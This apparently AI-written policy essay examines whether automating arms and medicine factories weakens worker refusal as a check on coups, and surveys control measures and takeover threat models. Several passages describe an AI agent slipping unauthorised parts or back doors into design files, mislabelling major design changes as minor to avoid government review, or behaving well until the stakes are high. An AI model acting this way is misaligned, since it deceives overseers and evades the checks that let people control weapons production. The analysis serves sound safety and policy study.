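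The more people an illegal order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse it or tell a journalist. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then about 99% if the order needs 500 people (1 − 0.99^500), but only about 5% if it needs five. Real refusals are not independent, because workers persuade and protect each other. Managers can also usually replace one objector. But five people are easier to choose for their loyalty than 500, so the calculation may understate how much a small workforce would help someone planning a coup.

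The Jolly George also shows a limit of this argument. The dockers did not make the weapons. They blocked their release to a particular customer, which is one of the four production decisions. They could still have refused if the factory had had no workers. To remove that check as well, a government would have to automate its ports and railways, or build weapons that need neither, such as drones that can fly from the plant to their users.

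### How much refusals have achieved

This check was arguably never very strong. The Jolly George was only one ship, and Poland and Soviet Russia fought on until an armistice that October. Workers have made weapons for most wars without refusing, and many have been glad of the wages.

Connelly, writing for the socialist website Counterfire, claims much more for the dockers, describing their action as the best-known part of a working-class movement that stopped Britain from helping to crush revolutionary Russia. The refusal did spread. The University of Warwick's archive guide *Form your Councils of Action!* lists a June 1920 article in the National Union of Railwaymen's newspaper that praised the dockers and committed the union's members to refuse any material meant to help Poland. But the boycott may not explain the government's decision to stay out of the war, even though both happened in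 the same year.

Ireland, then in revolt against British rule, provides better evidence. Dublin dockers followed the London example but refused to handle British munitions, and Irish railwaymen joined them. University College Cork quotes the British commander in Ireland, General Nevil Macready, who called this "a serious set-back to military actions". Macready had no reason to flatter the strikers, although he may have wanted to stress the difficulty to his government.

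The Irish case is also closer to what Davidson and colleagues fear, because the weapons were for use in the workers' own country. People may be more willing to refuse when the weapons would be used against their neighbours rather than a foreign army. Even a refusal that would not stop a war can be useful against a coup, because a coup usually has to succeed quickly, and a delay of a few days gives courts, legislators and loyal troops time to act.

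Fujimoto and Benz give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a computer report that five American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Fujimoto and Benz use his decision to ask whether automated military systems can leave room for one person to disobey in this way. Petrov's case was about firing weapons rather than making them, but the same question applies to an arms plant.

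Workers' power to refuse is not always good. The dockers were not accountable to voters, and workers could just as well block weapons for a country that was defending itself, or medicines for people they disliked. If automation removes this check, a formal one might replace it, such as a rule that several independent officials must approve every large arms order, though repealing such a rule would be easier than replacing a workforce. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that societies will have to build such checks and balances into AI systems and the way they deploy them, so that no single party, including the AI, is in charge.

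### Nobody in charge, or too few people

The gradual delegation and concentration arguments lead to different predictions about what happens when a minister who has bought an automated drone plant orders it to stop. If the gradual delegation argument is right, stopping the plant is impossible or ruinous. If the concentration argument is right, the plant stops at once because it obeys only the minister.

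In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that a state which no longer needs its citizens' labour may neglect them, and that power could then collect among officials, executives and owners of capital. But he finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would lose power themselves unless the AI were misaligned, because they are few and well informed, and they want to keep their power. Defenders of the delegation argument reply that leaders also compete with one another, so a leader who hands more decisions to AI may beat one who holds back. They add that some leaders would accept a loss of control after their deaths in exchange for wealth and status for life.

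Measures that keep people from handing control to AI can make it easier for a small group to seize power, and measures against such a seizure can encourage people to hand over control. An AI that instantly obeys the head of government would keep someone in charge of an arms plant, but a coup would need the same obedience. Spreading production among many rival companies makes it harder for a few people to command it all, but it also strengthens the competition that pushes companies to delegate decisions to AI. Requiring several people to approve important decisions, and giving each of them time to understand what they approve, would help against both dangers. It would also slow production, so rivals would have to accept the same rule.

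Concentration of control seems the more serious worry for weapons, because a government is usually the main buyer and already has a chain of command whose leaders want obedient machines. Medicines have more buyers, and their regulators are separate from the makers. A small group would also gain less by commanding a tablet plant, so gradual delegation to AI and too few suppliers seem the bigger dangers for medicines.

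Either process could also help a hostile AI take control. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* says the process interests him partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. If that AI turned out to be misaligned, the workers who might have refused its orders would already be gone.

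## The view that automated production can be kept under human control

People who expect humans to stay in charge of automated factories usually point to permissions, inspections and the time it takes to rebuild a production line. They think AI will spread through industry slowly enough for companies and regulators to catch mistakes. Another argument is that slowing automation does harm, because factories that depend on manual labor already fail to deliver shells and medicines that people need.

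### From a better model to a different factory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where "normal" means comparable to electricity or the internet. They separate three kinds of progress. Researchers improve methods, for example by training a better language model. Companies build applications, which are products that use a method for a particular job. People and organisations adopt the applications and rearrange their work around them. Each kind has its own speed limits, and a sudden jump in methods does not remove the limits on the other two.

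If a developer released a model that planned production much better than any earlier one, a pill manufacturer would still have to connect it to the plant's manufacturing execution software and test it on the plant's products and machines. The company would then have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy inspectors that the batches were still sound. The inspection would take just as long even if the model sped up the programming.

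Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a model to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the model had been relying on diagnoses doctors had already made. A factory model could fail in the same way if it learned to spot bad batches by whether staff had already set them aside.

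Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because engineers could safely expand road testing only gradually. A plant that makes insulin has a similar problem, since nobody will let an AI learn by ruining thousands of batches. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI may have to learn separately at each company.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns against confusing access with use. It reports that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Similarly, a company could buy AI software for every plant and find that operators still plan production in a spreadsheet.

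### Limiting what the AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable. They want to prevent that capability from giving AI more power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings.

Most of the proposed controls come from existing engineering. For example, a tablet plant might give an AI agent the job of scheduling production. Under "least privilege", a principle from cybersecurity, the agent's account can edit the schedule and nothing else, so it cannot open the recipe database. A circuit breaker stops the agent if it moves more than a set number of batches in an hour. If the agent fails, a fail-safe returns the plant to the last schedule that a person approved. Monitoring software alerts a planner when something looks unusual, and auditors periodically check whether the agent is doing its job.

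Narayanan and Kapoor put little faith in a human in the loop if that means a person who approves every output. They think this gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving outputs without checking them or the company loses business to a less careful rival. The writers who fear gradual delegation say much the same. But Narayanan and Kapoor think people can supervise well without reviewing everything, and they expect such supervision to make up more and more of human work.

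Supporters of this view expect companies to pay for controls on AI because badly controlled AI makes costly errors, and they want regulation and liability to cover the cases where companies don't. Medicine factories are a good example, since regulators already supervise them closely. A draft European rule would also limit the kinds of AI model that these factories may use in critical steps.

### Whether drone factories could match nuclear weapons

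Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics", which is a serious gap for arms plants. A book chapter on military AI by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke partly fills it. They think autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human operator, are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They define such a catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years, and think production limits and costs are a large part of why it is unlikely.

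Maas and colleagues take their cost estimate from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He supposes that a small drone costs $100 and kills one person in half of its attacks. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, costing $20 million, which he doubles to $40 million to cover delivery. By comparison, an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. Maas and colleagues conclude that drone swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically. To gauge output, they cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones in the following decade.

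The war in Ukraine has made that forecast out of date. Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 for more than 110 billion hryvnias, or roughly $600 per drone. By Aguirre's arithmetic, killing a million people would take two million drones, less than half the number Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Production limits alone no longer rule out a catastrophe of the size the chapter describes.

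But the drones also cost more than Aguirre assumed. At $600 each, the drones and delivery for an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost about $240 million, the price of five Minuteman missiles with their warheads. Most of Ukraine's small attack drones also need a pilot and have a short range. An attacker would have to get two million of them to cities in several regions, past any defences there, and make them work without pilots. The chapter's conclusion therefore probably still holds, but it now depends more on delivery, guidance and defences than on factory output.

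Maas and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that civilian companies sold around five million consumer drones in 2020, and that governments might raise military output quickly if they saw swarms as decisive in a war between equally matched states. They also leave open whether drones could cause a catastrophe by carrying biological or chemical agents. Their argument covers only very large attacks, but someone who used an automated arms plant to seize power in one country might need only a few thousand drones.

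### The shortage of shells and missiles

The case for automating arms production starts from how slowly existing factories increased output after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Before the invasion, American plants made about 14,000 shells a month for the standard 155 mm gun. According to the US Army, they had reached about 40,000 a month by 2025, short of its target of 100,000. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but it had delivered only about half of them by the deadline.

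Missile production takes even longer to expand. In January 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin agreed to raise production of the main interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system from about 600 a year to 2,000, over seven years. Patriot batteries protect cities as well as soldiers, so a shortage of interceptors can lead to civilian deaths. If automated lines could have closed these gaps sooner, the decision not to build them harmed people, although nobody can identify the victims.

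It is hard to tell how much of the delay automation would have removed. The United States had not made TNT, an explosive used to fill shells, since 1986, and European manufacturers wanted long-term orders before they would pay for new production lines. Robots can't solve either problem. They help most where skilled workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and fixed automation can do much of that work. A company can build a faster line for forging shells without letting any AI help decide how many to make or who gets them.

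### Medicines that people fail to make

The evidence that problems start inside the plant is stronger for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and linked 62% of the shortages to manufacturing or quality problems. In November 2022 its inspectors found serious quality-control failures, including shredded records, at an Indian factory owned by Intas Pharmaceuticals. The factory supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. Production there stopped, and in 2023 hospitals had to ration cisplatin.

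People can also contaminate what they make. Operators shed skin and bacteria, which are dangerous in injected drugs, so the FDA advises manufacturers to design sterile production lines that need as little handling as possible. In 2012 a Massachusetts pharmacy shipped steroid injections contaminated with mould. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 infections and 64 deaths. Federal prosecutors said the pharmacy had sent out drugs before sterility test results came back.

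These cases call for different remedies. A robot in a sealed cabinet would keep an operator's skin away from a vial. Software that refused to print a shipping label until the sterility result arrived might have stopped the contaminated steroids, if managers could not override it. Electronic records are harder to shred than paper, though a dishonest manager may still falsify them. None of these remedies requires a general-purpose agent, so the record of human failure is a much clearer argument for automation than for handing decisions to AI.

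Low drug prices also limit the benefit. The FDA traced many shortages to these prices, which give companies little reason to make older drugs or invest in better quality systems. A company that earns almost nothing from an old injectable drug will not buy robots to make it unless a government or a group of hospitals pays more for reliable supply.

Critics of automation should compare an automated plant with existing plants, including those where records were shredded, rather than with one whose staff never make mistakes. Under Chin and colleagues' broad definition, a health service that cannot obtain cisplatin has already lost some control, and a well-run automated plant could restore that control.

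### Competition could wear the safeguards down

If the argument about gradual delegation is right, a race between rivals could loosen all these safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races have happened before and that governments know how to end them. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines cut corners on safety until regulation made companies bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the careful self-driving car company has done best. Waymo became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence after deploying cars more aggressively, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

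Supporters of this view admit that liability has not worked for social media, where it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. Some harms from medicine factories are easier to trace. A contaminated vial, for example, has a batch number that leads back to a plant. But when several companies let software drop an unprofitable antibiotic, it is much harder to say who is responsible for the patients who go without, and liability will do little to prevent such shortages.

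Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that tolerates unsafe AI mostly harms its own citizens, so it has little reason to race other countries. They compare this to nuclear power, which had no arms race, unlike nuclear weapons. The comparison supports their case for medicines but weakens it for weapons, because a ministry at war may accept a higher risk of accidents at home to get drones to the front sooner.

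Their reply also depends on governments that can write and enforce good rules. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the US federal government is bad at ordinary policymaking and has not yet acted even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency requirements. They conclude that it should get better at this work, but a critic could fairly answer that companies will not wait for it to improve.

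### Agents are harder to test than machines

An engineer can test a tablet press at every speed and pressure it will use, but nobody can test an agent on every instruction it might receive in ordinary language, because the possible instructions are endless. Kapoor, Narayanan and several co-authors address this problem by proposing to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard. An agent that schedules production correctly 99 times and then orders the wrong ingredient might have high average accuracy and still be unfit for a medicine plant.

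Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. An agent that took instructions too literally would therefore fail at minor tasks, such as ordering stationery, before it was given important ones. This argument is less reassuring about deceptive systems than about clumsy ones, because a deceptive system might behave well until the stakes were high. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and they expect AI to improve methods of detecting it as well.

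The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group accepts that restricted permissions and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but compares relying on them against a much more capable adversary to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their staff are loyal.

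Under least privilege, an engineer can check that the scheduling agent cannot write to the recipe database by testing the database's access controls, without having to predict the agent's behaviour. This check would be less reliable if the agent could find a flaw in those controls that the engineer had missed. Least privilege also doesn't prevent harm within the agent's permissions, so an agent with access only to the schedule could still delay insulin by scheduling it last.

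The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the magazine Asterisk, they jointly advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and giving none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also say current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. Their examples include nuclear weapons and data centres but not arms or medicine factories, though a country's only vaccine plant would seem to qualify.

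### Past speeds may not hold

Factories took decades to adapt to electricity, but a language model can read a manual and work with existing software. The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious institutions, while the most aggressive adopters determine the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which, in 2024, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Much of the difference between the two figures is probably due to what each survey counted as use.

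The self-driving example can also be challenged. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the AI Futures Project sees the two decades that self-driving cars took as a sign of how inefficiently current AI learns from data. If future systems learn as quickly as people, they might master a new production line in weeks rather than years.

However, its own argument is mainly about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it acknowledges "more barriers" to industrial uses that require robots and refitted factories. It predicts that AI will help overcome them, partly by getting through bureaucracy faster. AI therefore seems fairly likely to spread slowly in medicine plants over the next few years. Slow adoption is less likely in arms plants, where the buyer can waive many of its own rules. It also offers no protection against attackers, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, do not have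 to go through slow organisational adoption. For protection against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on controls over the physical steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

### What would change their minds

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within about a decade. The statement defines this as AI that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they can do, faster and more cheaply. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Their research group's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) gives evidence against this from two case studies, but two cases are few, and the leading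 AI companies are trying to automate AI research.

High test scores would not persuade them. They agreed in 2025 that AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but said this would be little evidence of whether it could replace people at work. They regard how quickly organisations adopt AI for high-stakes tasks as a key measure. In production, the strongest evidence against their view would be a regulator letting general-purpose agents approve batches of medicine within a year or two of the agents' invention, or a plant's agent getting around well-designed permissions.

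People who support automation as a way to reduce shortages would have reason to reconsider if highly automated plants had as many recalls and stoppages as older ones, or if one faulty software update shut down several automated plants at once.

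## How far weapons factories are automated

In the newest American arms plants, software mostly plans materials, schedules work and writes instructions for the people who build the weapons. People still choose what to order, approve designs and accept the finished product. At the best-documented new plant, they also do nearly all the physical work. Ammunition plants often have more robots but can make only a narrow range of products.

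### A drone factory with almost no robots

Anduril Industries, a Californian company founded in 2017, makes drones and military software. At Arsenal-1, its plant near Columbus, Ohio, it builds the Fury, a jet drone that flies alongside crewed fighters, scouts ahead of them and can fire missiles. Production began in March 2026. The US Air Force chose the Fury for production in June. The first Ohio-built aircraft left the line on 27 July, 557 days after Anduril announced the project, according to the trade magazine Plant Services.

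"We are definitely automation-free to start here," John Malone, who runs Anduril's aircraft production, said of the Arsenal-1 plant in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Reporters who toured the plant in March saw a large, sparse hall. Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) describes 22 workstations. Technicians assemble the airframe at the first four, then install the hydraulics, fuel system and electronics. The landing gear goes on at station 12, followed by the wings and engine, and the last three stations are only for testing.

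At Anduril's Arsenal-1 plant, Malone wants people to build the aircraft by hand first and learn which jobs are worth automating. He used to work at Tesla, where he saw the company try to automate everything on the Model 3 line and end up building cars in a tent in the parking lot. Anduril expects to automate painting, moving aircraft and handling materials first, according to Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026).

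The plant's capacity depends on how many hours people work. With one shift, an aircraft moves to the next station every five days. At that rate, a year of about 250 working days would yield 50 aircraft, Anduril's initial goal. The reported capacity of 150 a year assumes three shifts a day.

About 30 people started the line in March, and Anduril had about 140 workers at the site by late July, according to WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026). The company had forecast 250 by the end of the year. By 19 October it had more than 300 by its own count, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). Anduril has promised 4,008 jobs by 2035.

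Anduril plans to hire thousands of people at its Ohio plant, so it is not planning a lights-out factory, which would run without workers on site. The hiring promise is weaker evidence about how Anduril will build drones in 2035. Ohio is supporting the project with $310 million in grants and a job-creation tax credit that could be worth more than $450 million, which gives the company a financial reason to promise jobs. The plan also covers seven production buildings, so Anduril could meet its hiring total even if it heavily automated individual production lines.

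### What the production software does

Anduril's production software, Arsenal OS, combines business planning with manufacturing execution software, so the same system handles parts lists, work orders, tests and production data, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Takes Software-Defined Approach to Hyperscale Defense Manufacturing*. Cushman explains in *Anduril looks to commercial industry as it aims to scale* that it is more a common interface to several programs than a single program.

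One of those programs, BuildOS, made by the company Dirac, writes assembly instructions. If an engineer moves a fuel line inside the Fury, someone has to work out whether technicians can still reach the bolts behind it, reorder the steps and replace the pictures. BuildOS keeps a digital model of the aircraft and the factory, infers the assembly steps from the geometry and updates the instructions when the design changes.

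Dirac says this cut the average time to write a set of instructions from 12 hours to 90 minutes. Before that, more than 100 Anduril engineers spent about half their time on such work. These figures come from a company release reported by D2P Magazine and have not been independently checked. Dirac also claims a speed-up of about ten times, but going from 12 hours to 90 minutes is a speed-up of eight times.

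Dirac describes BuildOS's reasoning as deterministic, meaning the same design data should always produce the same instructions. This makes an error easier to reproduce and trace than one from a language model. D2P Magazine's account does not make clear whether an engineer has to approve new instructions before they reach the factory floor. If nobody does, the technician following them is the first person who could notice a mistake.

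Arsenal OS also includes Warp Speed, software from the data company Palantir that plans materials and helps phase in new versions of a product. In a press release on Business Wire, Anduril's chief information officer claims that the company has become up to 200 times better at anticipating and responding to supply shortages. That figure means little unless we know what Anduril measured.

Shield AI, another drone maker, also uses Warp Speed, and Ursa Major, which makes rocket engines, built what it calls an "AI-native" manufacturing execution system on it. This shared use weakens one reply to the takeover argument, that rival owners would use different systems. Each company presumably runs its own copy with its own passwords, but a flaw in the shared code could affect all of them.

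Arsenal OS could eventually influence what Anduril makes. Anduril lists "threat-based operational analysis" among the software's functions, alongside work orders and parts lists. Defense News' *Anduril to open software based manufacturing hub to scale production* (2024) reported plans to connect simulations of enemy threats with planning and production. If a simulation showed that a new radar could detect the Fury, the same system could then help engineers test a design change, buy parts and issue new work orders. This would shorten the time between a military judgement and a finished weapon, though the Air Force still decides how many Furies to buy.

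### Shipyards, shell lines and drone workshops

On 6 October 2026 Anduril and the US Navy announced Arsenal-2, a plant near Baltimore that will make parts for Virginia-class submarines. Anduril describes it as a "software-defined shipyard", according to Seapower Magazine's *Anduril, U.S. Navy Invest $6.6B to Expand America’s Submarine Industrial Base* (2026). American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026) calls the plan "highly automated". The plant will not open until 2030, so both descriptions are of a planned factory. Anduril expects to create 3,100 direct jobs there.

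Anduril's submarine business may automate inspection sooner. Gecko Robotics will supply robots and software to check components, starting at a smaller Anduril plant in California. According to MarineLink's *Gecko Robotics, Anduril to Accelerate American Shipbuilding with Robotics, AI*, Gecko says it has cut inspection times for forged parts by up to 90% for other customers, and that people with no experience can do useful work after an hour's training. These claims are unchecked, but if they are right, much of the expertise behind the decision to release a part would move from the inspector to the software. An experienced inspector who saw a strange echo on an ultrasound scan might suspect a faulty probe, while someone trained for an hour would probably accept the result on the screen.

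In a pilot at General Dynamics Electric Boat, one of the two companies that build Virginia-class submarines, scheduling software cut a planning job from 160 hours of manual work to under ten minutes, according to the U.S. Navy. A planner using such a tool can compare many schedules in a morning, but will not have worked through any of them by hand.

Hadrian makes metal parts for defence and space companies, and says its software does much of the programming and planning that skilled machinists used to do. In March 2026 it opened a plant in Cherokee, Alabama, to mass-produce submarine components, with $900 million from the Navy and $1.5 billion in private capital. The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) calls the plant "highly-automated", but the Navy, as a funder, is not a neutral source. Machining is easier to automate than final assembly,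 because a milling machine can follow a program for hours, while fitting hydraulic lines inside a cramped airframe takes many small, awkward movements.

Artillery shells are simpler still. Presses shape hot steel, lathes cut it to size, and other machines fill it with explosive, with robots moving the heavy parts between them. The German company Rheinmetall opened a large shell plant at Unterlüß in August 2025 and planned to reach 350,000 shells a year with about 500 workers, or about 700 shells per worker. The plant relies mostly on fixed automation and needs very little of what people now call AI.

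Ukraine makes far more drones than any of these plants, mostly by hand. Hundreds of companies assemble small attack drones from motors, circuit boards and printed or moulded frames, and change the designs when soldiers report new kinds of enemy jamming. Software plays a larger part in deciding which drones they make than in assembling them. Since 2025, Ukrainian units have earned points for strikes confirmed on video, and they can spend the points on equipment in Brave1 Market, a state-run online shop. Soldiers choose what to buy, so popular models get more orders. Officials set how many points each kind of target is worth but don't plan each order.

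Chinese arms plants are harder to assess. State media show robots working in some of them, but the footage doesn't show who sets production targets or approves designs. Independent reporters rarely get the kind of tour that Anduril gave, so the footage is poor evidence of whether Chinese plants are more or less automated than American ones.

In the table, "claimed" marks statements that rest on the word of a company or its customer.

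| Production | What to make | Recipe or design | How the machines run | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal-1 | Air Force orders aircraft; software plans materials | Engineers design; software rewrites assembly steps (claimed) | People assemble almost everything by hand | Staff test each aircraft; the government accepts it |
| Arsenal-2, from 2030 | Navy contract | Built to the Navy's submarine design | "Software-defined" production (claimed) | Robots and software help inspect (claimed); submarine builders receive the parts |
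| Hadrian, Alabama | Navy and submarine builders need the parts | Customers supply designs; software helps turn them into machine programs (claimed) | Highly automated machining (claimed) | Customers accept the parts |
| Rheinmetall, Unterlüß | Government orders | Established shell designs | Mostly fixed automation, with about 500 workers planned (claimed) | Tests, then acceptance by the customer |
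| Ukrainian drone makers | Ministry orders and soldiers' purchases in an online shop | Engineers, who revise designs often | Mostly hand assembly | The ministry or military unit accepts the drones |

Software is most established in the middle columns, where it turns a design into instructions and, in some plants, runs the machines. Inspection is probably the next decision that people will partly hand over to software.

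### Why a flexible plant matters more than a fast one

Someone who seized control of a shell production line could increase production or stop it. The line's presses and dies fit a few sizes of steel tube, and switching to drones would mean replacing most of the equipment. A government can also tell fairly easily what such a plant makes.

Anduril designed Arsenal-1 to switch between products. Its equipment can be moved, power and other utilities come from overhead, and the company avoids large cranes and fixed test rigs. Malone calls this "fungible space and fungible workforce". Stone reported for Reuters that by the end of 2026 Anduril planned to make the Barracuda cruise missile, a classified weapon and the Roadrunner, a drone that intercepts other aircraft, there.

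A plant that can make several weapons reduces a company's commercial risk. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*, the Pentagon hesitates to pay for mass production until a company has a factory, but a factory without orders can ruin the company. Anduril took that risk when it started the Fury line before the Air Force had chosen its drone over a rival from General Atomics.

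Flexibility also gives software more influence over what a plant makes. In a fixed plant the product depends mainly on the machinery, while in a flexible one it depends more on design files, parts lists and work instructions. An AI agent or a disloyal manager who can change those files might be able to alter the product without controlling any robots. For example, they could add an unapproved radio module to the parts list and an installation step to the instructions, which a technician would then follow. This would be one practical way to build in the hidden back doors that Karnofsky imagines.

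Technicians might notice a part that does not belong in the aircraft. Those who launched Anduril's Fury line know how to build the whole aircraft, and at first they follow each one from station to station. As output grows, Anduril plans to have each technician repeat the work of one station. Malone sees an advantage in this, because a new worker then has to learn only about two and a half days' work. Such a worker would also be less likely to recognise a part that does not belong.

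Frequent design changes make unauthorised ones harder to catch. Anduril models its manufacturing on that of Tesla, which introduces dozens of engineering changes a week on its running production lines, according to Mobility Engineering Technology. An unauthorised change would be much less conspicuous among 40 others in the same week than in a plant that changes its design twice a year.

Still, reviewing every change need not take many engineers. If an engineer spent two hours on each of 40 weekly changes, the work would occupy two people full time. By Dirac's figures, BuildOS could free the equivalent of more than 40 Anduril engineers, so Anduril could assign some of them to careful review if it were willing to accept a short delay.

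The need for physical parts limits what software can do. The Fury has about 5,000 kinds of part and uses a commercial business-jet engine, which somebody has to order and a supplier has to agree to provide. Divergent Technologies is trying to loosen this limit by 3D-printing AI-designed parts and assembling them with robots on demand. Its partnership with Palantir would offer such parts through Warp Speed when a customer's supply chain has a gap, according to New Equipment Digest. Even with printed brackets and airframe sections, the plant would still depend on outside suppliers for engines, explosives and chips.

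Faster production also brings dangers, because a small group's ability to seize power using an arms plant would depend on how many weapons it could get and how soon. At 150 Furies a year, Arsenal-1 would be a poor way to build a private air force quickly. Anduril expects the finished campus to be able to make tens of thousands of autonomous systems, but has not yet shown that it can. A plant with that capacity would be both fast and flexible, and its security staff would have to guard its design files as closely as its entrances.

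### What arms law covers

The best-known American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version covers the design, development, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions, and requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

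The directive regulates what a weapon can do, not how a factory makes it. It covers a drone that chooses its own targets, even if people assemble every part by hand, but not a robot that makes rifles without human help, because the rifle has no autonomy. The rule closest to production requires retesting weapon software after changes, which would apply to an update to a drone's targeting program but not to a new factory schedule. The directive is also internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

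At UN talks in Geneva, governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. An expert group has been working on elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Its draft text covers weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention, and how people should control them. Even if that text became a treaty, it would not require a person to approve work orders in a drone factory.

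Arms control can also restrict production. Fujimoto and Benz list it among the activities that agreements may limit, along with development, testing, deployment and use. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons ban the production of those arms, and the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do so for the states that have joined them. These bans depend on what is made, so a nerve agent is illegal whether people or an AI make it, and a lawful missile remains lawful even if nobody works on the factory floor. Fujimoto and Benz define arms control for military AI in terms of limits on developing and deploying it, and do not propose limits on AI in arms plants.

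United States procurement rules allow only an authorised official, usually a contracting officer, to commit the government to buy a weapon. Standard supply contracts require the manufacturer to maintain an inspection system that the government finds acceptable, and give officials the right to inspect goods during manufacture. An authorised government representative then accepts the product. The Defense Contract Management Agency often does this work at the contractor's plant. Between purchase and acceptance, the rules generally leave the manufacturer free to let software schedule the work, write instructions and run machines.

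Where the government controls a weapon's approved design, the contractor needs its consent for major changes, such as those that affect safety or performance, but can usually make minor changes by its own procedures. An AI that could label a major change as minor might avoid the government's review, so the labeling of changes needs as much protection as the design files.

The Navy's contract for Arsenal-2 is worth up to $2.9 billion, and its payments depend on production, which gives the Navy more reason to check the parts than the methods used to make them. *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production* (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026) quotes Anduril's chief strategy officer, Christian Brose: "It's really the government buying the results of what we're able to produce." But submarine parts get unusually close scrutiny. Since the loss of the submarine Thresher in 1963,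 the Navy has required documents proving the quality of the materials and work that keep the sea out of the hull. Software may produce some of that evidence, but an inspector can still cut up a sample part and test it.

An American arms manufacturer must register with the State Department even if it sells nothing abroad. Export rules also require a person inside the company, called an "empowered official", to sign applications for export licences. This employee may investigate any part of a proposed export and refuse to sign without being punished. The same rules treat giving technical data to foreigners as an export, which is probably why Anduril runs BuildOS in a cloud service that complies with them.

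These rules are better suited to stopping a rogue company, or an AI inside one, than a government that misuses its own weapons. The contracting officer, the inspector and the officials who grant export licences all work for the executive branch, and a president who wanted drones for use at home would not need an export licence. Congress could withhold the money, and courts could intervene if they learned of the plan in time. The few hundred people at Arsenal-1 could also refuse to build the aircraft. No procurement rule requires Anduril to keep that many workers, so this check could weaken as the company automates.

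## How far medicine factories are automated

On the most automated tablet lines, software measures the product, adjusts the machines and discards anything outside the limits while the line keeps running. People still choose the product and set the recipe, and the law requires a person to approve each batch. Few companies have used newer kinds of AI where they could affect the medicine, and European regulators have not yet decided which kinds they will allow.

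### Why a medicine factory has a quality unit

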